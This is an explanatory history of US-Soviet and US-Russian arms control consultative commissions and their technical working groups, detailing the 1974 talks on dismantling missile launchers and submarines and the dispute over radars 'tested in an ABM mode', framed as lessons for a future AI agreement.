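# Technical working groups under arms control consultative commissions, and what an AI agreement could take from them

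## What are consultative commissions and their working groups?

In arms control, a consultative commission is a standing body in which two treaty parties work out how to implement the treaty and discuss doubts about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972 to oversee their first agreements on strategic nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia set up a later one, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), under the New START treaty of 2010. Both worked in private, usually in Geneva. When a matter needed detailed drafting, the SCC could give it to a working group, a smaller group drawn from both delegations to prepare that one matter for the commission. No two countries have such a body for artificial intelligence, so anyone designing one will probably look first at how the nuclear ones ran.

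### Why the treaties left details open

The SCC came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements on 26 May 1972. One was an interim agreement on offensive missile launchers. The other, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited each country's defences against such missiles to two small areas. It has only sixteen articles, and several leave technical details open. In Article VIII the parties promised to destroy or dismantle excess systems "under agreed procedures within the shortest possible agreed period of time", but the treaty specifies neither the procedures nor the period. The parties still had to settle how much of a launcher must be dismantled before it stops counting as a launcher, and who must notify whom when the work is finished. Under Article II, any radar "of a type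 tested in an ABM mode" counts as an ABM radar, but the treaty does not define that mode.

These gaps mattered more because the ABM Treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other. Each government relied on national technical means, meaning its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The treaty was the first to forbid a party to interfere with the other side's sensors, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner on the SCC, testified at the hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had shifted around 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because US sensors could monitor launchers more readily. A rule for scrapping a launcher therefore had to produce a result that the other side could recognise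 from a distance.

Weapons also change while a treaty is in force. The ABM Treaty had no end date, and it allowed both sides to modernise and replace their systems. SALT II, a follow-on treaty signed in June 1979 that never entered into force, left the SCC to agree on criteria for deciding which future aircraft would count as "heavy bombers". Graybeal told the senators that the task had already run into difficulty inside the US government, which had not yet tried to negotiate criteria with the Soviets. Amending a treaty for each such question would have been slow, since an amendment to the ABM Treaty had to enter into force by the same procedure as the treaty itself.

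In the first session of SALT, in 1969, both delegations agreed that a permanent two-nation body would probably be useful for carrying out an agreement and for dealing with questions of compliance, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). This short official history refers to problems that "would inevitably arise". The updated version that Congress received in 1979, when SALT II was before the Senate, refers instead to problems that "might possibly arise".

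### How the SCC got its rules

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required the parties to establish the SCC "promptly" and gave it seven tasks. The parties would use it to consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations, volunteer information to assure confidence, discuss unintended interference with national technical means, and agree on procedures and dates for dismantling. The other three tasks were broader: to consider possible changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty, and proposals for further limits on strategic arms. The governments made little use of these. *SCC*, a mid-1980s article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found that neither side had chosen to negotiate or amend agreements there. It added that the commission could not impose sanctions and succeeded only when political leaders on both sides wanted a solution.

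A joint working group of the two SALT delegations wrote the commission's founding documents. Graybeal led the American side and V. V. Smolin led the Soviet side, which included Colonel V. P. Starodubov, later the Soviet commissioner. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* (1972) records the group's opening session on 30 November 1972. An American colonel wrote it and Graybeal approved it, so the Soviet positions in it come through American notes. Smolin began by confirming that all discussion would be ad referendum, meaning provisional until the full delegations approved it, which let the group trade wording without binding either side. Graybeal then produced a draft that merged the two sides' texts.

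The Soviet side had proposed a single set of draft regulations, but Graybeal wanted two documents. The first would be short, fit for publication, and signed on behalf of governments. The second would contain the operating rules, which the commission could amend without the formal government action needed to change the first.

Smolin and Graybeal also disagreed about how often the commission should meet. Smolin wanted it to meet only on request. He saw no reason for delegations to gather just to learn that neither had a question, and he thought that if regular sessions were the norm, the press would take any special session as a sign of trouble. Graybeal replied that a regular schedule would attract less speculation, and that the commission's remit was so wide that it was unlikely to run out of things to discuss. The governments largely sided with Graybeal. The *Memorandum of Understanding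 Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), signed on 21 December, provided for at least two sessions a year, plus any that either commissioner requested. Each government would send a commissioner and a deputy, with whatever staff it thought necessary.

The operating regulations took longer, and the last dispute before the winter break was over how to label the draft. The delegations worked from a joint draft text, which showed agreed wording and, in brackets, each side's version of what was not agreed. On 18 December, according to the U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), Smolin's delegation wanted to drop the words "Joint Draft Text" and the "ad referendum" footnote from the regulations. In exchange for this and some other changes of form, it would accept paragraph 8, on privacy. Graybeal refused. He argued that the title described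 the document's contents while the labels described its status, and that his instructions left him no room on the point. His colleague John Shaw suggested, half joking, that they sign the memorandum and treat the regulations as informal guidelines. The same group finished the regulations the following May, and the commissioners signed them on 30 May 1973, at the SCC's first official meeting.

### What the Regulations allowed

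The Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission consist of nine paragraphs, most of them a sentence long. Each country's half of the commission, called a component, is made up of a commissioner, a deputy, secretaries and advisers. Under paragraph 5, each component may invite to a meeting whatever advisers and experts it considers necessary, and the other side has no say in the choice. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that each government decided how many advisers to send, in what fields and from which agencies, and that it could adjust the mix to suit the work.

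Paragraph 6 is the only legal basis for the working groups. It allows the commission to set them up "to consider and prepare specific matters" but gives them no power to make decisions. It does not specify who chairs a group, how large it is, how long it lasts or how it reaches a view, so the commissioners could design each group to suit its problem.

Under paragraph 7, the commission may make a written record of the results of a discussion "if necessary". The record is made in two copies, each in English and Russian, and both texts are equally authentic. This is demanding for a technical group, because each term must mean the same thing in both languages for the parties to have agreed to the same thing.

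Paragraph 8 caused the most argument. It requires the commission to conduct its proceedings in private and lets it publish them only "with the express consent of both Commissioners". Buchheim thought privacy made exchanges candid but conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal defended privacy on more practical grounds, arguing that it let a government raise an ambiguous event and get an explanation before outsiders declared a violation and concluded that the agreements were failing.

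After Buchheim read out the rule, the committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked whether it let the Soviet Union keep the United States silent. Graybeal answered that it had been made clear during the negotiation of this "very controversial" paragraph that no commissioner held a veto over the US government, which could publish even the proceedings if it judged this to be in its interest. The text contains no such exception, so his reading rests on the negotiating history and his own memory. He said no case had yet tested it. Six congressional committees received a record of every understanding reached in the SCC, but not the minutes.

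### How a session worked

Buchheim described four levels of work, much the same as in any international negotiation.

- In plenary meetings the two full components faced each other. At the start of a session they also exchanged the notifications that earlier agreements required.
- Less formal meetings usually brought together only the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries.
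- Working groups met for drafting and other purposes.
- The executive secretaries kept up a traffic of their own on both procedure and substance.

The meetings generally alternated between the Soviet mission in Geneva and an annex of the American mission. The press learned little more than the opening and closing dates of each session and the date and place of each meeting. Sessions varied in length. The third ran for eleven weeks in the spring of 1974, and in it the delegations completed the rules for dismantling missile launchers and ABM systems. The fifth, in early 1975, lasted just over two weeks. Between sessions, the commissioners could write to each other through diplomatic channels.

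Buchheim said that compliance disputes, which drew the publicity, took up only a small fraction of the discussion. The "overwhelming preponderance" of the time went to implementation, where working groups had the most to do. He also said that neither he nor his staff decided which compliance questions the American side would raise. An interagency group in Washington prepared the facts and options for the President. An American expert in Geneva therefore needed approval first from the commissioner and then from officials in Washington, and the Soviet expert also answered to his own government.

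### The later commission

The BCC's legal basis is Article XII of New START, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and Part Six of the treaty's Protocol. It had more rules to oversee than the SCC because New START provided for inspections on each side's territory, a shared database, and an exchange of telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The parties could still ask the commission to resolve compliance questions and to agree on measures to make the treaty work better. They could also raise any new kind of strategic weapon that one of them believed was emerging.

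The biggest difference from the SCC's charter is that the parties could use the BCC to change the Protocol and its technical annexes without a formal amendment, provided that the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet that the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation issued while the treaty was awaiting the Senate's consent, explains that substantive changes would still need that consent. As examples of technical matters, the bureau cited earlier agreements on confirming the dimensions of a submarine missile's first stage and on giving notice of rescheduled activities. It offered no general test for telling technical changes from substantive ones, so the two governments had to decide case by case.

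The negotiators of New START modelled the BCC's rules on experts and subgroups, in Part Six, closely on those of an earlier body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), which the two countries created with the START treaty of 1991. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party may send "members, advisors, and experts" to a session, and the commission may form working groups from any of them to consider specific questions. A session can go ahead without either commissioner, in which case another delegate, including an expert, may lead. If the parties agree to take up a question raised late, they must allow time to change the make-up of their delegations, so that a party can bring in a specialist. The 1973 Regulations have no comparable provision.

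The BCC's discussions were confidential, as the SCC's had been, but its written agreements and results were public unless the commission decided otherwise. The JCIC had already adopted this distinction, which the SCC's Regulations had not made.

### Timeline

The ABM Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew from it, as recorded in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a page on the reference site AtomicArchive. New START was to last ten years, with one extension of at most five years, and has now expired. The later dates below come from *New START Treaty*, a chronology kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

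| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | SALT opens; the delegations soon discuss a permanent commission | CIA |
| 26 May 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement | ABM Treaty |
| 21 December 1972 | The two governments establish the SCC | Memorandum of Understanding |
| 30 May 1973 | The commissioners sign the Regulations and open the first session | CIA |
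| 3 July 1974 | The two governments sign the SCC's first dismantling procedures in Moscow | CIA |
| 31 July 1991 | The two countries sign the START protocol that creates the JCIC | JCIC Protocol |
| 13 June 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty | AtomicArchive |
| 8 April 2010 | The United States and Russia sign New START, which provides for the BCC | NTI |
| 5 February 2011 | New START enters into force | NTI |
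| February 2021 | The parties extend New START by the full five years | NTI |
| 21 February 2023 | Russia announces that it is suspending its participation | NTI |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires | NTI |

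## How did a 1974 working group write the rules for scrapping missile submarines?

The interim agreement of 1972 capped each country's missile launchers but let either government add launch tubes on modern nuclear submarines if it gave up older launchers in return. Launchers on older nuclear submarines qualified, as did those of land-based intercontinental missiles deployed before 1964. The SCC worked out what giving up a launcher involved over three sessions. In the last, from 2 April to 19 June 1974, it gave the submarine questions to a working group that included naval officers.

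The CIA later released the American delegation's minutes of that session, Standing Consultative Commission (1974), in a 386-page file. Americans wrote the accounts of what Soviet officials said in discussion, but the file also includes translations of the Soviet drafts and prepared statements, so the record of who proposed which wording is fairly solid.

### What a scrapped launcher had to be like

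Before the working group met, the delegations had already agreed on four tests for any dismantling procedure. They stand in paragraph 3 of the protocol on offensive arms:

- The launcher must end up in a condition that rules out launching a missile from it.
- The other side's national technical means must be able to detect any attempt to bring it back into use.
- Bringing it back must not take substantially less time than building a new one.
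- The owner must not delay the work unreasonably.

If restoring a wrecked launcher takes about as long as building a new one, a country that cheats gains little by starting from the wreck, and the other side has months to notice.

The procedures turn these tests into physical steps. At a missile silo, the owner first removes the missiles, warheads and mobile equipment, then the fixed launching and fuelling gear. Next it dismantles or destroys the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks (the structures at the silo's mouth) and removes the dismantled parts. The silo must then stay open for six months, which gives satellites time to photograph it even if cloud blocks some passes. After that, the owner may fill it with earth. To use the silo again, the owner would have to replace nearly everything that had made it a launcher.

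The companion rules for missile defences, *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems*, require the same waiting period. They cover surplus launchers at test ranges and an unfinished American site at Malmstrom, in Montana. At Malmstrom, the Americans had to cut off the metal reinforcing rods on the radar buildings. Where work on the walls had begun, they had to leave the building uncovered for six months, but they could bury bare foundations without waiting.

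The deadlines were also tied to an event that satellites could see. Dismantling had to begin no later than the day the replacement submarine began its sea trials, and end within four months of that day for a land-based launcher or six for a submarine. The delegations defined the start of sea trials as the day the submarine first moved under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. G. I. Ustinov, the Soviet commissioner, said on 14 May that they had chosen this moment because national technical means could verify it. Graybeal gave a similar reason for changing "first tested" to "first flight-tested" in the American definition of a modern submarine missile. "Test" could also cover laboratory or drawing-board work, and the procedures had to be ones that satellites could check.

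One rule came out much vaguer. The Americans had wanted to allow each side no more than four missile submarines in the water but not yet on sea trials at any one time. They gave this up at the second session, and the delegations agreed instead that the number of replacement submarines under construction should fit a "normal construction schedule", meaning one consistent with each country's past or present practice. That is a looser standard than a fixed number for judging whether a country is building too fast.

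### What Washington let Graybeal concede

More than two weeks after the session opened, Graybeal still had no instructions from Washington. Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, on the White House staff, told Henry Kissinger that this was "something of an embarrassment", since the Soviets were ready to discuss substance. They wanted a finished text for the coming Moscow summit. They also warned that the Soviets would start dismantling older missiles within eight or nine months. If the two sides had not agreed on rules by then, Washington would have to accept whatever method Moscow chose or start a needless quarrel over it. Their memos of 9 and 15 April are in the same file as the National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974).

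The agencies in Washington disagreed about fairly little. The Defense Secretary's staff and the Joint Chiefs' staff preferred stricter rules for some land sites, but the Defense staff had indicated they could accept looser ones. Both were firmest on prior notification, a Soviet warning before a replacement submarine went to sea. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended going along with them "for now".

Kissinger's instructions, dated 18 April, gave Graybeal different amounts of room on different points.

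- He was to give priority to destroying part of the launch pad at surface sites, destroying the headworks at silos, and getting the American proposals on submarines accepted.
- He could give up a proposal to sink old submarines at sea if the Soviets would not announce the sinkings beforehand. He could also accept the Soviet wording on surplus defensive launchers.
- He had to ask for new instructions if, after several weeks, the Soviets still refused every form of prior notification. The same applied if they would not agree to keep intercontinental missiles away from dismantled launch sites.

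On everything else still in dispute he could negotiate the wording himself, as long as he protected the priorities.

### Working through the brackets

Both delegations worked from a joint draft text from the second session, dated 16 November 1973. It covered the whole subject but still had disputed wording in brackets in several places. The two executive secretaries, Colonel C. G. FitzGerald and A. S. Yereskovsky, went through the English and Russian versions until they matched, and the commissioners exchanged the result on 19 April as "preliminarily agreed". Either government could still ask for changes, and Graybeal repeated the usual rule that "nothing is agreed until all is agreed". Working from a joint draft narrowed the argument, because each meeting could take up one or two bracketed phrases and a delegation that wanted to reopen settled wording had to do so openly.

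The commissioners settled the bracketed text on land-based launchers themselves. On 23 April Graybeal proposed that the owner of a surface site destroy a circle of launch pad 30 metres across. Three days later Ustinov proposed 10 metres, pointing out that this would cut the work ninefold because a circle's area grows with the square of its diameter. The two men talked privately after the meeting, and by 30 April the text read "at least 20 meters". Graybeal's instructions required only "an area of the launch pad", so he could settle the number without consulting Washington. Twenty is halfway between the two proposals, which suggests that the number was a compromise rather than the result of a technical calculation.

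On 23 April Graybeal said that the owner of a silo site must destroy its control bunkers to meet the test on reactivation time. Eight days earlier, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger that destroying them would not lengthen the time the Soviets needed to reactivate a site, though it would cost them a good deal. Ustinov made much the same point on 26 April, and the Americans dropped the demand. As part of the same bargain, the Soviets accepted a ban on storing, supporting or launching intercontinental missiles at dismantled sites, though Kissinger's staff had thought they were unlikely to. So at least one of the technical arguments the Soviet delegation heard that week was a bargaining position that Kissinger's advisers did not believe.

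Wording agreed for one weapon could be reused for another. Apart from notification, the only dispute over the text on surplus defensive launchers was whether the owner must destroy a silo's headworks "and" its other surface structures, or could choose between them with "or". Graybeal had permission to accept the Soviet "or", but on 3 May he argued for "and", citing the rule for offensive silos. Ustinov had come to the same meeting with a draft that followed that rule.

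### A group for "naval matters"

Submarines were harder because the two sides disagreed about both the method and the vocabulary. On 30 April Graybeal set out four American options:

- sink the submarine in international waters at least 2,000 metres deep, with a month's notice;
- scrap it in a shipyard;
- cut out the section of hull that held the missiles;
- for one old type only, which Washington called the H-class, take out the launch tubes and the structure around them and then repair the hull.

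The Soviets liked the option of removing the tubes, but wanted looser requirements and wanted the option to apply to every type of missile submarine. They wanted to keep the hulls for other work, which the protocol allowed, and Ustinov spoke repeatedly of "reasonable economy of effort and funds".

On 3 May he proposed a working group under the two deputy commissioners, Brigadier General Georgi and V. P. Karpov, assisted by experts. He thought it would need only a meeting or two. He also offered that if the two sides found a solution on submarines, Moscow would consider the American definition of a modern submarine missile, which it had until then called superfluous. Graybeal asked for time to discuss the idea with his delegation and accepted on 7 May. The group would compare the two positions, clarify the terminology and, if it could, make recommendations to the commissioners. Under the SCC's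 Regulations, no working group could go further than making recommendations.

The working group met the same day. Karpov was ill, so the executive secretaries chaired. Georgi and Karpov took over on 10 May, but within days Georgi was called back to Washington on other business. FitzGerald stood in for him, and Karpov said he had "absolutely no objection". The Americans had also replaced a departing lieutenant colonel with a naval officer, Commander G. Atkinson. He arrived in time for the first meeting and joined Lieutenant Commander R. K. Martin on the American side. Captain V. P. Kuznetsov was the Soviet naval expert. The chairmen were not specialists. FitzGerald told Karpov that he too was approaching the subject as a layman, and suggested that he might take part as a specialist once they got to radars.

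Ustinov's estimate of a meeting or two was optimistic. The group met at least five times in its first two weeks.

### Agreeing on what a fairwater is

A missile submarine of the period could have an inner pressure hull that resisted the sea and an outer hull around it, with various structures on top. At the second session two other officers, Captain Mazerkin and Commander Owens, had discussed dismantling at length without clearly agreeing on what to call these parts. As a result, Martin told the group on 15 May, the Americans had for a long time not realised that the Soviets counted the outer hull as "superstructure". One American draft was meant to let the owner restore the submarine after removing its tubes, but its wording barred the Soviet side from replacing the outer hull. The Soviets had been objecting to this restriction, which the Americans had not intended.

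The naval officers soon understood each other, but disagreement over how much of that understanding to write down held the group up. The American list had nine terms. The Soviets wanted three, and Yereskovsky said they were not there to compile a dictionary of naval terms. He also objected to calling them "definitions", since the purpose was only to interpret words that had caused trouble. Atkinson answered that officials in both governments who had not sat through the discussions would have to judge the procedures. He added that scrapping a submarine, or cutting out its missile section, needed none of these terms, and that they became necessary only when the Americans tried to accommodate the Soviet wish to keep the hull.

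FitzGerald then produced a shorter list of seven terms and said he saw no problem with using the Soviet wording for the main three. On 28 May the commissioners initialled a document with four terms.

| Term | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Sail | The structure above the outer hull that encloses the bridge, the conning tower and retractable devices such as periscopes |
| Fairwater | On submarines whose launch tubes rise into an extension of the sail, the structure above the outer hull that immediately encloses the tubes |
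| Superstructure | On submarines whose launch tubes do not rise into a fairwater, the structure above the outer hull that encloses the tubes where they stick out of the pressure hull |
| Launch tube | The cylinder that is welded to the pressure hull and encloses the missile, including the complete launcher |

The document applied only to the submarine section of the procedures and did not need a minister's signature. Ustinov called it an internal SCC document, and the commissioners entered it in the meeting record in both languages.

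### Which submarines could go back to sea

The delegations were also arguing about the distinction between "fairwater" and "superstructure". On 17 May Karpov asked what exactly the Americans found unacceptable in the Soviet proposal, and Martin answered in terms of what a satellite could see. On the H-class, the tubes rose into a fairwater behind the sail. Permanently removing the fairwater would visibly change the submarine's outline, so both sides could tell that it no longer carried missiles. On other types, the tubes lay under a superstructure. Once the owner had closed up the outer hull there, the other side would have no such assurance, and even counting missile submarines would become difficult.

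Karpov was not persuaded that satellites would miss the difference if the owner had removed the tubes and welded in new hull sections without openings, though he admitted that he was no naval expert. FitzGerald said that they were clearly getting different advice from their naval experts, and Karpov replied that the Soviet side considered its own information better. Neither side offered a photograph or a measurement, so they could not determine at the meeting who was right.

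They also argued about how much detail the text needed. The new American draft added the "hull liner" to the list of pressure hull parts that had to come out. Karpov asked whether anyone could remove the plating and the tubes and leave the liner behind. FitzGerald said no. Karpov replied that there was then no reason to mention the liner, or they would have to list the port tube and the starboard tube as well. Atkinson disagreed, saying that naming the liner did no harm if it came out anyway.

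The Soviets had a better objection about the sail. The American draft let the owner restore it, but only as far back as the front edge of the first launch tube. Karpov said that other equipment behind the tubes, unrelated to missiles, might also need a cover, and that the American rule would make the submarine look like a "two-humped dromedary". FitzGerald accepted that seaworthiness was a fair concern and thought engineers could address it within the agreed tests.

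The breakthrough came on 21 May. Karpov opened the meeting with a prepared statement rejecting the American draft. FitzGerald read out a history of the concessions each side had made, and Karpov asked what it meant for their effort to reach agreement. Later in the meeting, Karpov read a second statement offering to limit the Soviet procedure to older nuclear-powered submarines, provided that the Americans accepted in principle how much the owner had to remove and that the hull could stay seaworthy. He had evidently brought both statements with him, so the Soviet side had decided to make the offer before the meeting. But he presented it by referring to 17 May, when the Americans had told him that their main difficulty was a procedure covering every type of submarine, and that earlier discussion had shown the Soviet delegation which concession was worth making.

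FitzGerald called it a step in the right direction and took a 40-minute break with his advisers. He and Karpov then agreed privately to spend the next meeting, on 24 May, drafting a paragraph for the H-class alone.

The final procedures give the owner three options, all carried out in the open. It can scrap the submarine through extensive disassembly, or it can remove the missile section. On older nuclear submarines whose tubes rise into the fairwater, it can instead remove the tubes, the fairwater and every part of the two hulls that had openings for the tubes. It may then weld in new sections without openings and modify the sail and deck to keep the submarine seaworthy. Under any option, the tube hatches must stay open throughout the work. The text uses a visible feature to identify which submarines qualify for the third option, which was possible because the group had agreed on what a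 fairwater was. It names no class of submarine and no longer gives a construction date.

The Americans dropped their demands for the hull liner and an exact limit on the sail. In place of that limit, Graybeal read two understandings into the record on 28 May: any new hull section must be significantly shorter than the missile section it replaced, and a modified sail must look distinguishably different from the old one. His instructions were to "make clear" the first point. He did so orally, and it never entered the text of the procedures. Ustinov raised no objection, but a spoken understanding in confidential minutes is less reliable than an agreed paragraph.

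### The dispute over prior notice

Notification took longer to negotiate than submarine hulls, although it looked like a simpler subject. The Americans wanted each side to say in advance which shipyards it would use for dismantling, and how many launchers were on submarines due to begin sea trials in the next six months. Both delegations agreed that satellites could check compliance without this information. Graybeal argued that sharing it would place almost no burden on either side and would prevent misunderstandings, for instance about whether a new submarine was a replacement or an addition.

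Ustinov replied on 30 April that prior notice was unacceptable "as a matter of principle". He argued that mutual trust rested on keeping the agreements and on each side's ability to check them by its own means, and that the commission should not take over the work of satellites. On 10 May the Americans narrowed their request to submarines that the other side had launched but not yet taken on trials, so that they would be asking only about a past event. Ustinov answered that by this reasoning they could also ask about the start of construction, its completion and every other stage.

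He also thought another working group might be the answer. When he raised the idea on 7 May, Graybeal declined to commit himself. He raised it again on 28 May and proposed that Georgi and Karpov lead the group. Graybeal hesitated, saying that the deputies still had unfinished work on submarines and that perhaps he and Ustinov could deal with notification themselves. Experts had little to work with while the Soviets refused to discuss the substance of the American proposals, and Graybeal had complained that same morning that they had never done so.

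But at that meeting Graybeal had also removed the obstacle by announcing that the United States was dropping everything that "could possibly be construed" as prior notification, though it remained convinced of its value. His instructions required him to consult Washington if the Soviets rejected every form of prior notification, so he had presumably done so. The second working group was set up within days of this concession and only had to decide which past and present facts each side would report. It finished on 3 June.

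| Information | American position | Soviet position | Agreed text, 4 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers already dismantled | Include | Include | Included |
| Launchers in the course of dismantling | Include | Leave out, as it complicated the accounts | Included |
| Whether a land-based launcher was a silo or a surface type | Include | Leave out, as satellites could tell | Included |
| Launchers on replacement submarines that had begun sea trials | Include | Accepted on 14 May | Included |
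| Old launchers already replaced by new ones | Thought it unnecessary | Include | Included |
| Launchers on submarines in the water but not yet on trials | Dropped on 28 May | Leave out | Left out |
| Launchers on submarines due to begin trials within six months | Dropped on 10 May | Leave out | Left out |

The agreed wording has each side report twice a year, at the start of a regular session, "reflecting the actual status as of the beginning of that session". This excluded information about the future, in line with the Soviets' principle, but gave the Americans a fuller account of the present than Ustinov had offered on 7 May. A separate paragraph allowed either side to volunteer any further information it thought necessary to assure confidence.

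Fixing a single date also solved an accounting problem. In April Kuznetsov had worked out about ten awkward cases, such as a launcher whose dismantling began before one session and ended before the next. Graybeal replied on 23 April that on the opening day of a session every launcher was in one state or the other. This one would appear first as in progress and then, six months or so later, as complete. The other side could then apply a simple check:

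launchers dismantled + launchers in the course of dismantling ≥ replacement launchers

If the total on the left fell below the number on the right, a country would have added new launchers without giving up enough old ones.

### The last pair of brackets

On 5 June the commissioners exchanged complete joint draft texts in a fifteen-minute meeting. In the text on offensive arms, only the paragraph on where dismantling could take place still had disputed wording in brackets. It included both sides' versions, with footnotes to show whose they were. The American version required "major shipyards, located in designated areas", while the Soviet version required only "designated areas".

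The working group narrowed the disagreement to a few words but could not resolve it. In April the Americans wanted the two sides to agree on particular yards in advance, which the Soviets treated as another form of prior notice. On 7 May Ustinov offered broad areas instead, such as the Atlantic and Pacific for the United States and the Northern and Pacific for the Soviet Union. Ten days later FitzGerald combined the two ideas. Karpov questioned him closely about what made a shipyard "major", and Atkinson said that any place would do if its water was deep enough for a missile submarine or something larger. Lieutenant Colonel DeSimone, another American adviser, pointed out that the designated areas presumably had shipyards in them anyway.

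Both texts then went to the capitals. Washington finished its review by 17 June and found no major problems. It told Graybeal to initial the documents in Geneva by the next day if possible, leave on the 19th, and save the signing for the Moscow summit. Ustinov said he was expecting his own instructions on the shipyards "from hour to hour".

Karpov telephoned at half past ten on the night of 18 June, and by eleven the Americans were at the Soviet mission for a 45-minute meeting. Ustinov gave them a sentence from Moscow. It said dismantling would take place only at "plants (shipyards)" that built and repaired submarines, on the northern and Pacific coasts of the Soviet Union and the Atlantic and Pacific coasts of the continental United States. This gave the Americans the reference to shipyards they wanted without requiring the Soviets to name one. Graybeal asked to add "or destruction" after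 "dismantling". He also confirmed that "plants" meant the same as "major shipyards", and put on record that the Atlantic coast included the Gulf of Mexico.

The two missions retyped the affected pages. At 1:45 the executive secretaries, with Kuznetsov, DeSimone and the interpreters, began checking the English text against the Russian, and the commissioners initialled the documents soon after 2:15. They agreed to tell the press that they had met for an hour on 18 June and two hours on 19 June, without mentioning the time of day, and then had champagne.

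In his closing statement, Ustinov credited the two working groups with making agreement possible on submarines and notification. That seems fair but incomplete. The experts had found out what the other side meant, narrowed long disputes to a few words, and written paragraphs that worked in both languages, but their superiors decided to give up prior notice and provided the final sentence on shipyards.

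The two governments signed both sets of procedures in Moscow on 3 July, and the Soviets expected the texts to stay confidential. Each protocol allowed the SCC to amend the procedures "as it deems appropriate", so the commission could correct a technical rule without amending the 1972 agreements.

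## What happened when the technical question was also a political one?

The naval officers of 1974 could agree on what a fairwater was because they could point to one. Some terms in the ABM Treaty depended instead on what a weapon was for, or might become, and the most troublesome was "tested in an ABM mode". Article VI barred both countries from testing air defences, which shoot at aircraft, in that mode, and from giving them the ability to stop strategic ballistic missiles. Without these bans, a government could have kept to its permitted ABM sites and still built a nationwide missile defence out of anti-aircraft batteries.

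### The SA-5 radar

Since the treaty did not define an ABM-mode test, the American negotiators stated their own reading of the term on 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union did not sign the statement. According to the summary in the State Department's 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing, the United States would count a radar as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it made measurements on a target re-entering the atmosphere, or worked in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range. The statement exempted radars used for range safety or for instrumentation, which means recording what happens on the range.

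In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence concluded that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, had been tracking strategic missiles in flight. The State Department thought the Soviets might have been measuring their own missile tests precisely, upgrading the SA-5 to stop missiles, or collecting data for a new anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system or a new system to defend against both aircraft and missiles. The department judged that a real upgrade would take much more testing, of a different kind, and large, visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system. No such changes had appeared.

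Graybeal ranked this as the most important of the eight compliance issues that the United States raised. By the time the American side took it to a special session of the SCC in early 1975, it had become part of a fight in Washington. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Ford, Kissinger (1975) noted that the press was already speculating about the issues just raised in Geneva. The Ford Library's minutes of the 5 March meeting show Kissinger complaining that Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the talks, was using loopholes and ambiguities in the first agreement to build a case against the Vladivostok accord. Ford and Brezhnev had reached that accord, an outline for SALT II, the previous November.

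The Soviets replied in Geneva that none of their air defence radars had been tested in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or instrumentation. The second claim closely followed the exemption in the American statement. The Americans had offered that exemption without getting the Soviets to accept the rule it qualified. Graybeal recalled that the Soviets had mentioned the statement, and told the senators that it "may have hurt us". Buchheim remembered the Soviets avoiding any reference to the statement while keeping their arguments carefully consistent with it.

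The radar activity stopped a short time later. The 1979 report records no Soviet admission and gives no reason. The timing suggests that the complaint worked, though the Soviets may have finished collecting the data they wanted.

### The understandings of 1978 and 1985

Since the Soviets could have started again, the commissioners spent parts of 1977 and 1978 working out what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. On 1 November 1978 Buchheim and Ustinov initialled an Agreed Statement. As the US government later described it, a radar was tested in an ABM mode if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked strategic missiles in conjunction with an ABM radar that was tracking and guiding an interceptor. This definition was narrower than the American reading of 1972, because tracking a missile was not enough by itself.

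The two sides also agreed not to test air defence and ABM components at the same time on the same range, and not to use air defence radars to measure strategic missiles. This removed much of the dispute about purpose, because an American analyst who could not tell why a Soviet radar was on still had a fair chance of telling whether it was on during an ABM test.

Radars built purely as test instruments stayed exempt, so the commissioners had to stop the exemption from becoming a loophole. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, set out where such radars could stand. The rules turned partly on whether a radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. They also used a measure of strength called potential, the average power sent out in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres. (The State Department report printed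 for the Senate gives the area in square miles, a slip that would have raised the limit about 2.6 million times.)

| Radar used only as a test instrument | Where it could stand |
|---|---|
| Phased array, potential above 3 million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased array, potential up to 3 million, measuring strategic missiles | ABM test ranges, or places at which strategic missiles were aimed in tests |
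| Phased array, potential up to 3 million, not measuring strategic missiles | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |
| Any other type | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |

Buchheim's statement also dealt with radars that might detect a missile by accident. Early-warning and space-tracking radars could follow strategic missiles as part of their normal operation. For other radars, a missile merely passing through the field of view did not count as tracking. If a doubtful case came up later, the parties would bring it back to the SCC.

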